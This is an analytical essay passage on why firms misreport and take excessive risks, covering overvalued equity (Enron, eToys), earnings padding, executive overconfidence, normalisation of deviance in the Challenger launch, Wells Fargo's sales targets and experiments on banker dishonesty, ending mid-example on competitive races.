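At first, a high share price helps managers by making their options valuable, capital cheap and recruitment easy. But managers know more about the firm's prospects than outsiders do, so they are usually the first to suspect that the firm can't earn enough to justify the price.

They could admit this and let the price fall. But shareholders would lose money at once, and Jensen expected the typical board to reply, "If you can't do it we will get someone who can." Even a small disappointment is expensive. He cites research in which share prices fell by about 5% on average when a firm missed analysts' earnings forecasts and rose by 5.5% when it beat them.

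So managers try to look as if they are delivering the growth investors expect. They use their expensive shares to buy other companies, and they spend cheap capital on risky projects that will probably lose money. They count next quarter's revenue early and postpone this quarter's expenses, and some eventually commit fraud.

The accounting tricks get harder to sustain because each one reduces the next quarter's results. Suppose a firm sells $10 million of goods every quarter but reports growth of 10% a quarter. In the first quarter it has to count $1 million of future sales early. The total counted early rises to $3.1 million by the end of the second quarter, $6.4 million by the end of the third and $11.1 million by the end of the fourth. That is more than the firm will sell in the whole next quarter, so it has to invent sales.

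Jensen's lecture *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity and the Current State of Corporate Finance* (2004) describes fraud at Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, a speech-recognition company. In the early 1990s its chief executive wanted to show six quarters of steady growth before listing its shares. He began by counting orders that customers were about to sign, and those orders went through within two weeks. Within two and a half years the company had faked millions of dollars of orders and hidden the goods in a warehouse, and the chief executive went to prison. The case illustrates the slide into fraud better than overvaluation, because Kurzweil was defending a price it still hoped to get.

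### Enron

Investors valued Enron at $70 billion at its peak. Jensen guessed that it was worth about $30 billion, because it had a good business and had transformed energy trading, but could not keep repeating that success. Its managers defended the other $40 billion by manipulating the accounts, hiding debt in partnerships and exaggerating the prospects of a broadband venture. A trading company depends on others trusting it to honour its contracts, so Enron lost the $30 billion business as well when the deception came out and destroyed that trust.

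Jensen calls a fall from $70 billion to $30 billion "value resetting", because the $40 billion was going to disappear anyway. Only the loss of the remaining $30 billion destroyed value. Yet a shareholder could do better out of the destruction than out of the resetting. Suppose she owns shares with a market price of $70 and a true value of $30. If the managers tell the truth, she has $30. If they defend the price, she sells a fraction s of her shares before the collapse and loses the rest, so she prefers the defence when

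70s > 30

which means whenever she can sell more than 43% of them. This holds even if the collapse is certain. An executive faces the same sum, apart from any personal penalty. The people who buy at $70 bear her losses as well as their own.

Some managers in this position don't plan to sell their shares. When the toy retailer eToys listed in May 1999, chief executive Toby Lenk's shares were worth $850 million by the end of the day. He reportedly told his finance chief, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." The company then built capacity and advertised for $500 million of sales, but sales peaked at $200 million. It filed for bankruptcy 21 months after listing. Lenk had sold none of his shares. Jensen guesses that investors who could not yet sell their own shares, some of them on the board, were putting pressure on him.

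Takeovers, share-based pay and short selling do little to correct overvaluation. A buyer can profit by taking over a badly run company whose shares are cheap, but not by paying $70 billion for a business worth $30 billion. Jensen compares paying managers of overvalued companies in shares to throwing petrol on a fire. Short sellers may run out of money before the price falls. Two successful hedge funds that rejected the valuations of internet companies closed shortly before the bubble burst.

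### When investors see through the manager

In Jensen's account, managers fool investors, at least for a while. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors are not fooled.

In his model a manager can raise this year's earnings by $1 if she gives up x dollars next year. She might cut customer service, for instance, or raise prices so that customers gradually leave. Investors see the earnings but not the sacrifice. They treat a fraction a of any rise in earnings as permanent, so at a yearly return of r the extra dollar adds a/r to the firm's value. If the manager is going to sell a fraction π of her shares at today's price and keep the rest, she gains as long as

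1 + πa/r > (1 − π)x/(1 + r)

The left side is the extra dollar plus the higher price on the shares she sells. The right side is her portion of next year's loss. If r is 10%, a is one half and π is 20%, the extra dollar adds $5 to the firm's value. She gets a fifth of that, $1, through the shares she sells, so the left side is $2. She will accept a loss of up to $2.75 next year to earn $1 today, whereas an owner who never sold would accept at most $1.10.

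Investors understand her incentives and subtract the padding they expect. If they expect $10 million, they treat a manager who honestly reports $100 million as if she had earned $90 million, and with the same figures her firm's value falls by $50 million. She therefore pads too, although the padding only offsets what investors deduct. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

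Shareholders cannot easily stop this, because cuts to maintenance, training or safety tests are as hard for them to see as cuts to a compliance programme. Because some shareholders need to sell part of their holding each year, a manager acting in their interests would also pad the earnings.

The pressure is weaker when this year's earnings are a poor guide to the future, as in a start-up with no finished product. If a is 0.1, the manager will give up only $1.65 for the extra dollar. Investors in such firms watch other numbers, perhaps orders or user counts, which managers may be tempted to inflate instead.

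Stein's result depends on spending that investors cannot see. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives the opposing argument that, in a perfect market, even a short-term trader benefits from long-term investment because the share price rises before the investment pays off. Share prices do tend to rise when firms announce more investment, and Jensen in 1986 took this as evidence that the stock market does not make managers short-sighted. Stein replied that short-sighted managers would announce only their best projects, which would please investors even more. The evidence therefore fits both views, and managers are most likely to neglect the kinds of spending that are hardest to see in a firm's accounts.

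### When shareholders want the speculation

In Stein's model shareholders would be better off if the padding stopped. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), in *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets*, described a market in which current shareholders gain from speculation and pay managers to encourage it. Investors disagree about what a share is worth, so its price has two parts:

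price = long-run value + value of the chance to resell to someone more optimistic

Suppose two groups of investors both value a share at $100 today. News will arrive next year, after which each group is equally likely to value the share at $120 or at $80. If the groups react independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will pay $120. Whoever owns the share can sell it to that group, so the share is worth $110 today (75% of $120 plus 25% of $80, ignoring interest). The extra $10 comes from the chance to resell. The price includes this $10 only if pessimists find it hard to sell short, because otherwise their selling would pull the price down.

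Now suppose the managers can start a venture that will lose money on average but that people will argue about more.

| | Existing business | With the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run value | $100 | $95 |
| What each group may think next year | $80 or $120 | $55 or $135 |
| Value of the chance to resell | $10 | $20 |
| Price today | $110 | $115 |

The venture raises the share price by $5 but destroys $5 of long-run value. Shareholders who intend to sell would want it, and they could get it by tying the managers' pay to the short-term share price. The investors who still hold the shares when the optimism ends would bear the loss.

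Giving shareholders more control over pay would not help here, because they chose the short-term rewards themselves. It might help in the case Jensen describes, where managers ruin the company at the expense of the shareholders who keep their shares.

*Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory using Regulation SHO, an American rule change that lifted restrictions on short selling. Firms then gave their chief executives fewer short-term incentives, as the theory predicts when pessimists gain influence over the share price. This is good evidence that speculation affects how firms design pay, but it doesn't show how much the short-term incentives had reduced firms' long-run value.

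### How managers of expensive firms behave

To test Jensen's theory, researchers must identify overvalued firms before they collapse. In *Overvaluation and earnings management*, Duong and Pescetto used 11,851 yearly observations of firms listed in London between 1995 and 2012. They predicted each firm's market value from its book value and profit, based on how investors valued these in its industry that year, and divided the actual value by the prediction. They called the 5% of firms with the highest ratios substantially overvalued and the next 15% relatively overvalued.

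They then looked for two ways of inflating profit in the following year. A firm can make generous accounting assumptions, or it can cut spending on things like research and advertising that would pay off later.

| Compared with other firms | Profit from unexplained accounting adjustments | Research, advertising and similar spending |
|---|---|---|
| Most overvalued 5% | Higher by 4.1% of assets | Lower by 5.8% of assets |
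| Next 15% | No clear difference | Higher by 5.0% of assets |

A firm in the top group with £100 million of assets would show about £4 million of extra profit on paper and spend nearly £6 million less on its future. Firms in the next group spent more, mainly when they were expanding. Their managers may have believed they could still earn the profits investors expected.

Duong and Pescetto also summarise a study by Badertscher, who found that overvalued firms relied on accounting adjustments for about the first three years and later began changing their business decisions. The longer a firm had been overvalued, the more likely it was to manage its earnings in ways that it later had to correct. Jensen predicted a similar escalation.

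In these studies, a firm is "overvalued" if it is expensive compared with similar firms. This measure would wrongly flag a company with a promising invention that is not yet in its accounts, and it would miss a bubble that covered a whole industry. The accounting measure can also flag the wrong firms, because it counts any adjustment that a standard formula can't explain as suspicious, and fast-growing firms have unusual accounts for innocent reasons.

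Duong and Pescetto controlled for growth prospects, profitability, debt and several other differences, but the contrast between their two groups is better evidence that growth alone doesn't explain the results. If it did, firms in the second group should have shown a weaker version of the first group's pattern. Instead, they increased their spending on the future rather than cutting it. The top 5% may still contain unusual firms for which both formulas work badly.

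Jensen cites a study by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, which found that American firms buying other companies between 1998 and 2001 lost a net $240 billion of market value in the three days around the announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in the whole of the 1980s. The buyers in 87 of the deals lost $397 billion, so the other buyers together gained about $157 billion. The buyers in those 87 deals had unusually high valuations and paid 71.6% of the price in shares, compared with 35.2% in other deals of the period.

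The buyers also lost $2.31 for every dollar they spent, when even a worthless purchase would have lost them only $1. Investors must therefore have been revising their opinion of the buyers themselves. Much of the $397 billion loss was a correction of the buyers' earlier overvaluation, so these figures are better evidence that overvalued firms make acquisitions than that the acquisitions destroyed value.

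The Canadian telecommunications company Nortel more clearly destroyed value. It bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion between 1997 and 2001, then wrote off and closed most of them. Nortel paid mostly in its own shares, which later fell by 95%, so sellers who kept those shares bore much of the loss.

### Fraud in booms

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) presents a model in which fraud is most likely in fairly good times, because investors check firms less carefully then.

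A simplified version shows why. Suppose an investor can spend $1 million to check a firm that reports good prospects, and would lose $5 million by funding a weak firm that had lied. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 20% of the firms reporting good prospects are weak. In a recession the investor thinks 40% are weak and checks them all, so lying seldom works. In a boom he thinks 10% are weak and trusts the reports, so weak firms can lie safely. In an extraordinary boom even weak firms are worth funding, so they have no need to lie. The 2004 version of *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* describes the conditions that produce the most fraud as "good, but not too good". If checking became cheaper, investors would keep checking in better times, and fraud would be concentrated in stronger booms.

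Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, found that newly listed firms were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. Weaker monitoring and short-term executive pay both contributed. The sample consisted of American firms that went public between 1995 and 2005, according to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013).

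Researchers may find more fraud from booms because the busts that follow prompt people to look for it. That would not explain why they find less fraud where optimism was greatest. The sample covers only one great boom, however, so this drop may be partly due to peculiarities of internet companies.

*Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers a different reason why frauds come in waves. When regulators concentrate on the worst offenders, those firms stop, but others become bolder because nobody is watching them. Fang and colleagues conclude that regulation synchronizes fraud across firms instead of eliminating it. Waves of fraud therefore don't prove overvaluation. But a national enforcement cycle would not by itself explain why fraud follows optimism about particular industries, so both explanations may be partly right.

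### Overvalued, or a good bet that failed?

Jensen estimated Enron's true value after it had collapsed, when it was easy to see that $70 billion had been too much. But a company with a 10% chance of becoming worth $700 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless is worth $70 billion today, even though that price will usually look too high in hindsight.

He also argued that managers who falsify the accounts must know that their shares are overvalued. This is probably true, but the theory is hard to test because the false accounts may have caused the overvaluation. Enron's managers, for example, helped inflate the price they later felt obliged to defend. Duong and Pescetto partly avoid this problem by measuring the share price a year before the accounting, although a firm that misreports one year may also have misreported the year before.

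There is evidence that overvaluation is not only apparent in hindsight. If share prices reflected only rational estimates, nobody could use public information to predict which shares would do badly after accounting for risk. In *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Investment*, Alti and Tetlock found that their model matched the predictable patterns in actual returns only when it assumed that people are overconfident and expect trends to continue. This supports the view that overvaluation exists across many firms, but it can't show whether a particular firm is overvalued.

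Managed earnings don't necessarily mean that a firm's business is weak. General Electric had a large and profitable business, yet it matched analysts' forecasts to the cent in 41 of the 48 quarters up to September 2001, which is hard to do without managing the numbers. A manager may smooth profits to convey something she knows and investors don't. The first orders that Kurzweil booked early were real, and counting them gave a fair idea of upcoming sales. Stein distinguishes costly actions that reveal which firms are good from the padding in his model, which reveals nothing because every manager does it. Later cash receipts usually show whether managed earnings were informative or padding, but only after investors have acted.

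Better evidence would have to come from before the outcome is known. One test is whether the shares would be worth their price to somebody who could never resell them, as they would be if the company were a justified bet on a new technology. If an investor in the $70 billion company puts its chance of success at 5%, its long-run value to him is $35 billion, and he must be relying on a more optimistic buyer for the other $35 billion.

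Another test is whether the firm's own forecasts support the price. If its internal plans assume far less growth than the price requires, the managers know that the shares are overvalued. Another sign is whether they are open about bad news. Warren Buffett has told shareholders in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, when he thought its shares were too expensive. By contrast, managers who buy companies to hide slowing growth, or keep funding a project because closing it would hurt the share price, are behaving as Jensen predicted. He suggested that audit committees should listen to short sellers, who can profit from finding such signs, but also from spreading unfounded doubts.

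A technology can be useful even when its price is speculative. Jensen gives railways, canals and telephone companies as earlier examples of new things that society overvalued, and all three were useful.

Internal forecasts show only what managers believe. An executive who sincerely but wrongly puts the chance of a $700 billion success at 10% will have plans that match the share price, and will see nothing to correct.

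## Overconfident executives and workplace norms

An executive can act on an inaccurate forecast without lying to anyone if she believes it. For example, the head of the chemical plant might sincerely underestimate the chance of an explosion.

An overconfident executive underestimates the cost of a risk. Where workplace norms are lax, nobody counts the cost, because everyone has come to regard the practice that causes it as normal. Distinguishing these two mistakes is more useful than blaming both on a company's "culture", as people often do, because that word can cover almost anything.

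Langevoort (2016), in *Cultures of Compliance*, distinguishes the sanction that would make a firm take proper care, the sanction it actually faces, and the sanction its managers believe it faces. Late penalties and limited liability reduce the sanction a firm faces. Overconfidence and norms distort what managers believe, which can lead to misconduct even where the penalties are large enough.

### Executives who hold their options too long

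Researchers infer overconfidence from what executives do with their own money. American executives typically receive stock options that last ten years and that they can exercise in full after about four. An executive's job and much of her wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious person would exercise the options early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) classifies a chief executive as overconfident if she ever keeps an option into its last year when the share price is at least 40% above the exercise price.

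Suppose an executive has an option to buy a share at $100 when the share price is $140. She can make $40 now by exercising the option and selling the share. If she waits and the price falls by 20%, to $112, her profit drops to $12. An executive who accepts that risk year after year presumably expects the price to rise.

By this measure, about 20% of chief executives at large American companies were overconfident between 1980 and 1994, and about 40% were in later data. Part of the increase may reflect larger option grants, which gave more executives the chance to qualify as overconfident. Two later data sources that should have identified the same people had a correlation of only 0.56.

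Chief executives who hold their options too long buy other companies more often, and investors react worse to their deals. They overspend mainly when the company has plenty of cash, because they think the market undervalues their shares and so dislike selling new ones.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) note in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* that executives who are not overconfident may also keep their options, because they want to postpone tax, have hedged the risk in another way, know that the shares really are cheap, or have a board that forbids sales. Kaplan and his colleagues checked the measure against four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with 67 future chief executives. The nine who later held their options too long had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, as one would expect of overconfident people. But nine is a small sample,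 and the consultants had not rated overconfidence itself. Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, rejects the measure because the state of the firm and the market largely determines when executives exercise their options.

Malmendier and Tate describe a survey in which American chief financial officers gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return. The actual return fell within it only 36% of the time. Because they were all predicting the same market, a single crash could have made most of them wrong at once, but the survey covered ten years.

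### From an optimistic forecast to fraud

Overconfidence can lead an executive to commit fraud she never planned. Suppose a finance chief discovers a shortfall in this year's profit, and admitting it would cost her $1 million in pay and prospects. She could hide it by counting some of next year's sales early, and if sales recover, nobody will notice. If they don't, she will have to admit a larger shortfall, which would cost her $5 million.

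Hiding the shortfall has a lower expected cost than admitting it if the chance of a recovery is above 80%. A realist who puts the chance at 60% expects to lose $2 million by hiding the shortfall, so she admits it. An optimist who puts the chance at 90% expects to lose only $0.5 million, so she hides it.

If sales don't recover, the optimist must either accept a certain loss of $5 million or hide a bigger gap for another year. Suppose exposure after that would cost her $8 million and the chance of a recovery is now 50%. Her expected loss from carrying on is $4 million, so a realist in her position would also carry on, even though a realist would not have taken the first step.

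Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 49 firms that the SEC had pursued over their accounts. They call 13 of the cases frauds. In these, the SEC described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive hand back money. In the other 36, the executives had mostly wanted to meet a budget or a forecast. Those misstatements started relatively small, and the median amount grew by 18% in the second year and another 26% in the third.

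They compared the 36 firms with others of similar size in the same industries. Profits, with the misstatements removed, fell by 38% at the median misreporting firm and by 31% at the median comparison firm, a difference that could be due to chance. So the misreporting firms had not been much unluckier than the others, but they had reported better results. They also kept hiring. Only 28% cut staff in the first year of misreporting, compared with 40% of the comparison firms, which suggests that their executives expected business to recover. But firms can also hire to look as if they are growing, so this doesn't prove that the executives were sincerely optimistic.

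In the 13 frauds, by contrast, underlying profit collapsed in the first year, but the firms kept misreporting after it had stopped falling. Optimism explains this poorly, since an executive who was only waiting for profit to recover would have stopped misreporting when it did.

The evidence that overconfidence caused the optimism is mixed. The accused executives at the 36 firms did not differ clearly from their counterparts in education or sex. They had less performance-based pay, which is evidence against bonuses having motivated them. Schrand and Zechman take lower performance pay as a sign of mild overconfidence, but the theories they rely on predict higher performance pay for extreme overconfidence, so they could have read either lower or higher pay as a sign of overconfidence.

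Schrand and Zechman found clearer evidence in the same direction using a larger sample, with 167 firms that misreported and 53,275 yearly observations of firms that did not. They scored each firm for signs of overconfidence such as heavy investment, acquisitions and borrowing. Sixty-one percent of the misreporting firms had a high score, compared with 47% of the others. This implies that about 0.41% of high-scoring firms began misreporting in a given year, and 0.23% of the rest. But the score may not isolate overconfidence, because heavy investment and acquisitions, which account for most of its predictive power, are also what Jensen expected from managers defending an overvalued share price.

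Share sales can help distinguish these explanations, since an executive who believes her own forecast should hold on to her shares. On average, the executives in Amiram and colleagues' sample lost far more on shares they kept than they made from sales, which fits overconfidence. However, some may have kept their shares because a large sale would have alarmed investors.

### Why firms promote people whose gambles succeeded

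Promotion can favour people who misjudge risk. Suppose a chemical company has 100 plant managers, and 20 of them sincerely think the $10 million upgrade is unnecessary. Each plant without it has a 10% chance of an explosion, so on average 18 of the 20 have no accident. Their costs are $10 million lower than those of the 80 managers who paid for the upgrade. If the company promotes the ten managers with the lowest costs, all ten will be people who underestimated the danger.

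Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, present a model in which overconfident managers are more likely to become CEO even when the board tries to maximise the firm's value. Li explains in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* that an overconfident manager takes more risk than she realises, which makes her more likely to produce the best result in the contest for promotion. Similarly, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the very best performers need not be the most able.

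Some evidence suggests that companies do promote this way. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) reports that firms hiring from within tend to pick the more confident candidate. Overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive where the directors were entrenched or sat on many other boards, perhaps because such directors mistake luck for skill. UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist* describes the same pattern among 10,595 American executives between 1994 and 2016.

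*Who shall succeed?* finds that boards that fire a chief executive tend to choose a successor who is neither overconfident nor timid. Boards may want some overconfidence, because in Goel and Thakor's model it raises the firm's value up to a point by offsetting an executive's caution. But overconfident chief executives in the model spend too little on gathering information, which would make it harder for them to discover that they were wrong.

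### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known about problems with the joints for years.

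In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had broken them to keep to a schedule. Each time the O-rings performed worse than expected, engineers investigated, found a reason to think the joint was still safe, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk.

| When | What the engineers found | What they then accepted |
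|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of tightening | A joint that differed from its design, since the rings still sealed it |
| 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a first ring on the second flight | Erosion, within a limit based on tests |
| 1984 | Rings had eroded on several flights | Erosion as a normal result of flying |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a first ring | Some gas getting past the first ring, since the second would hold |
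| April 1985 | A first ring had failed and gas had eroded the backup | Further flights, under a formal restriction that managers waived each time |

Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" describes how people come to accept a breach of a standard as the new standard because it has caused no immediate harm. Nobody would have approved a space shuttle booster joint whose backup ring eroded in 1977, but by 1985 such erosion was only one step beyond what the engineers had already accepted.

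Safe returns were weak evidence that the joint was safe, though each one seemed to confirm it. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 100 per flight, there would still have been a 79% chance of 24 flights without one. Twenty-four successes therefore hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 100,000, and people at NASA held estimates that far apart. The erosion of the joint's rings was more informative, because the engineers had not designed them to erode at all.

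On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers talked privately and then approved the launch.

The engineers' charts that night covered only flights on which rings had been damaged, and showed no clear effect of temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster looked at all 24 flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. The data existed, but years of accepting damage had put the burden on the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should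 have had to prove that it was safe.

Incentives also mattered. NASA had promised frequent flights, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. But a disaster would cost both organisations far more than a day's delay, so pressure explains the launch only if the managers also thought a disaster unlikely. Vaughan's account explains why they did. She also thought that tight budgets and schedules had shaped what engineers regarded as normal long before that evening.

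### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because employees had opened deposit and credit card accounts that customers had not asked for. It had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for this. The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017.

Wells Fargo's directors blamed a sales culture and a system of targets that made each other worse. The bank wanted every household to have eight of its products and expected sales to grow each year. Managers ranked branches and employees by their sales, and people who fell behind feared losing their jobs. The bank's own investigators warned in 2004 that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating. They counted 63 cases of sales cheating in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004.

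False accounts can raise sales targets, and higher targets tempt more employees to open false accounts. Suppose each employee at a branch can honestly open 100 accounts a year, and the target is always 10% above the previous year's average. If everyone is honest, the target is 110 every year and everyone misses it. If half the staff invent ten accounts each to reach 110, the average rises to 105 and the next target to 115.5. Honest employees now miss by 15.5 instead of ten, so more of them are tempted to cheat. New employees see that the people who reach the target cheat, and that managers praise them for their results.

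Senior managers had plenty of warnings but read them as reports about individual wrongdoers. *Whose Corporate Governance?* (Admati, 2024), a lecture, quotes the directors' finding that the bank's leaders were reluctant "to see the problem as systemic" no matter how many employees they dismissed. The chief executive was reassured that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs for misconduct each year. The bank had come to expect a steady 1%, much as NASA had come to expect some erosion.

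Targets were at least part of the cause. According to the directors, allegations of misconduct rose as the targets became harder to meet and fell after the bank lowered them. The effect of norms is harder to isolate, because the bank tightened its controls and dismissed people over the same period. The report also came from an investigation by the bank's own board, whose members had reason to blame the executives below them.

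The false accounts brought in little money directly. By the time it settled in 2016, Wells Fargo had refunded customers about $2.6 million in fees. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the SEC. However, the bank promoted its number of products per household to investors as proof of its success, so inflating that number may have supported the share price. Shareholders who sold before 2016 could have gained from accounts that later cost the remaining owners a great deal.

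### Experiments with bankers

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether the norms of a profession can make people cheat when the incentives stay the same. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked roughly half about their work and the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth $20, but participants received the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

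Nobody could tell whether any one banker had lied, but an honest group should win about 50% of its tosses. The bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6%, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been reminded of their profession reported winning 58.2%. If nobody had cheated, a gap that large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. The same reminder had no such effect on employees in other industries or on students.

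The effect of 6.6 percentage points is small in money, worth at most about $13 a person over ten tosses. It is still striking because asking a few questions about work did not change the rewards for cheating. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty. Thinking about work may instead have made the bankers think about money or competition, which would not require a shared norm of dishonesty.

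Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people, including bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest.

The later study was much larger, so it is strong evidence against a general rule that thinking about banking makes bankers cheat. The first result may still be real, because the first bank may have had worse norms than the others. Neither study can represent the whole industry, since banks choose whether to let researchers in, and those with the most to hide may refuse. The two experiments support the weaker claim that norms may differ between banks, but even this depends on one modest result that nobody has repeated at the original bank.

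### Executives outside work and in prison

If executives bring their own standards into a company, their private conduct should predict what happens there. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* that chief executives and finance chiefs with a record of legal offences, such as drunk driving, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Executives who owned unusually expensive houses, cars or boats were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but while they ran a company, its other employees committed more fraud and made more unintentional accounting errors.

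The result for expensive tastes is more relevant here because it concerns what happened around the executive rather than what she did herself. Davidson and colleagues attribute it to looser controls under free-spending chief executives. Alternatively, companies that already had loose controls may have paid more and attracted people who like spending money.

Langevoort describes a study that used leaked data from Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. Companies with more executives on the site were more likely to misstate their accounts, but they also obtained more patents. A board that chooses executives who ignore convention may therefore get both more innovation and more misreporting.

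Interviews with offenders offer more direct evidence of how they made their decisions. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School spoke to nearly 50 convicted executives for *Why They Do It* (2016). Few described weighing the gain against the chance and size of a punishment. Many said they had hardly thought about the consequences, or about victims they never met. *Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, 2018) drew on executives' accounts of financial fraud. The executives typically described getting involved in small steps, under the influence of the people around them.

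These accounts fit normalisation better than they fit Becker's calculating offender, but a convicted executive has good reason to say that he drifted into crime rather than planned it. Everyone Soltes interviewed had also been caught, and people who calculate carefully may avoid getting caught or stay just within the law. DuPont's executives, who decided to study PFOA only after someone sued, had evidently thought about liability.

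Incentives can also influence people who don't consciously calculate. An employee may copy the habits of successful colleagues without ever comparing costs and benefits, but the bonus scheme has determined who counts as successful. Soltes's interviews are therefore evidence that executives don't calculate expected sanctions, but much weaker evidence that penalties and rewards have no effect.

### Separating culture from incentives

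After any scandal, investigators can find emails that make the company's culture look bad. Firms that avoided a scandal may have similar emails that nobody has read. If people blame culture only after a failure, and could blame it for every failure, they can't use it to predict which firm will fail next.

Culture may also result from incentives. If a firm promotes cheats for ten years, its senior staff will be people who cheated and who regard cheating as normal. A culture that depends only on the pay scheme would disappear when the scheme changed. Norms are a separate cause only if people who face the same incentives behave differently under different norms.

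Comparing branches of one company can show this. Suppose some branches have high sales targets and others have low ones, and a survey taken beforehand shows where staff tolerate cheating. The table gives the share of employees who cheat in a year, using made-up numbers.

| | Staff disapprove of cheating | Staff tolerate cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Low targets | 1% | 2% |
| High targets | 2% | 5% |

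High targets and tolerance each add one percentage point on their own. If their effects simply added up, branches with both would have a rate of 3%. Their rate is 5%, and the extra two points come from targets and norms reinforcing each other, as the directors thought they had at Wells Fargo. If the two columns were the same, tolerance would not explain any of the difference in rates between branches.

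In real companies, staff may tolerate cheating because of something else about the branch, such as a dishonest manager, so researchers can better isolate the influence of colleagues by studying people whose colleagues change for an unrelated reason. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) does this using mergers between American financial advisory firms. It compares advisers at different branches of the same merging firm, who gained different colleagues. An adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues had a history of it.

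Because the comparison was within one firm, company-wide pay and rules can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence discussed here that other people's conduct has a separate effect. It doesn't show whether advisers absorbed a norm or just learned how to cheat and how seldom anyone got caught. In the second case, their colleagues had given them information about the expected penalty. It would help to ask advisers, before and after a merger, how wrong they think a practice is and how likely it is to be detected.

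Another way to test whether misconduct comes from a sales target or from workplace norms is to see how quickly conduct improves after the company abolishes the target. Conduct that depends only on the target should improve at once, while conduct that rests on norms should continue for a while, especially among long-serving staff. The test is hard to apply after a scandal, because firms seldom change a target without also changing their controls or dismissing people.

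A company could test for overconfidence by asking executives to write down the chance of an accident, and their evidence for it, before they approve a risky plan. If accidents happen at 10% of the plants that executives gave a 1% chance of an accident, the executives are overconfident. If their forecasts are accurate and they still approve bad risks, the problem is their incentives. Rare disasters would provide too few cases to judge the forecasts, so the company would have to check forecasts of more frequent events, such as leaks and failed inspections. Executives may also distort a written forecast that a court could later read.

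Normalisation leaves a different kind of record because the limit changes. An outsider can list every exception a company has granted and check whether each became the starting point for the next, as happened with the O-rings. New knowledge justifies some revised limits, but one sign of normalisation is that the company relaxes the limit after a harmless breach and never tightens it after a warning.

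Tolerating small breaches may also lead to large ones in companies generally. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, cites behavioural research to this effect and criticises compliance programmes that accept some misconduct. She points to companies that offend repeatedly, such as HSBC, a bank that paid $1.256 billion over money laundering in 2012 and agreed about five years later to pay over $100 million to resolve fraud charges. Repeat offences could come from a persistent culture, penalties too small to deter, or the number of people a large bank employs. Separating these explanations would require comparing HSBC's rate of offences per employee with that of banks facing similar penalties.

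Even informed observers find it difficult to judge a company's culture before anything goes wrong. Langevoort notes that successful firms are good at managing impressions and that their managers often believe their own myths. He quotes a compliance officer who said of his company's programme, "We just don't know if it works." In 2001 an article in the *Harvard Business Review* presented the chipmaker Intel as a model of how to avoid breaking competition law, but not long afterwards Intel was in serious trouble with competition authorities.

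## Competition that makes caution costly

An executive can judge a risk correctly, work among people who take safety seriously, and still take the risk because a careful firm would lose its business to a careless one. Every firm in an industry can reason this way, even if they would all be better off if they all held back.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner receives only if there is no accident. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A firm that rushes against a careful rival wins 90% of the time. Each firm that rushes adds an independent 10% risk of an accident, which would cost both firms 200 each.

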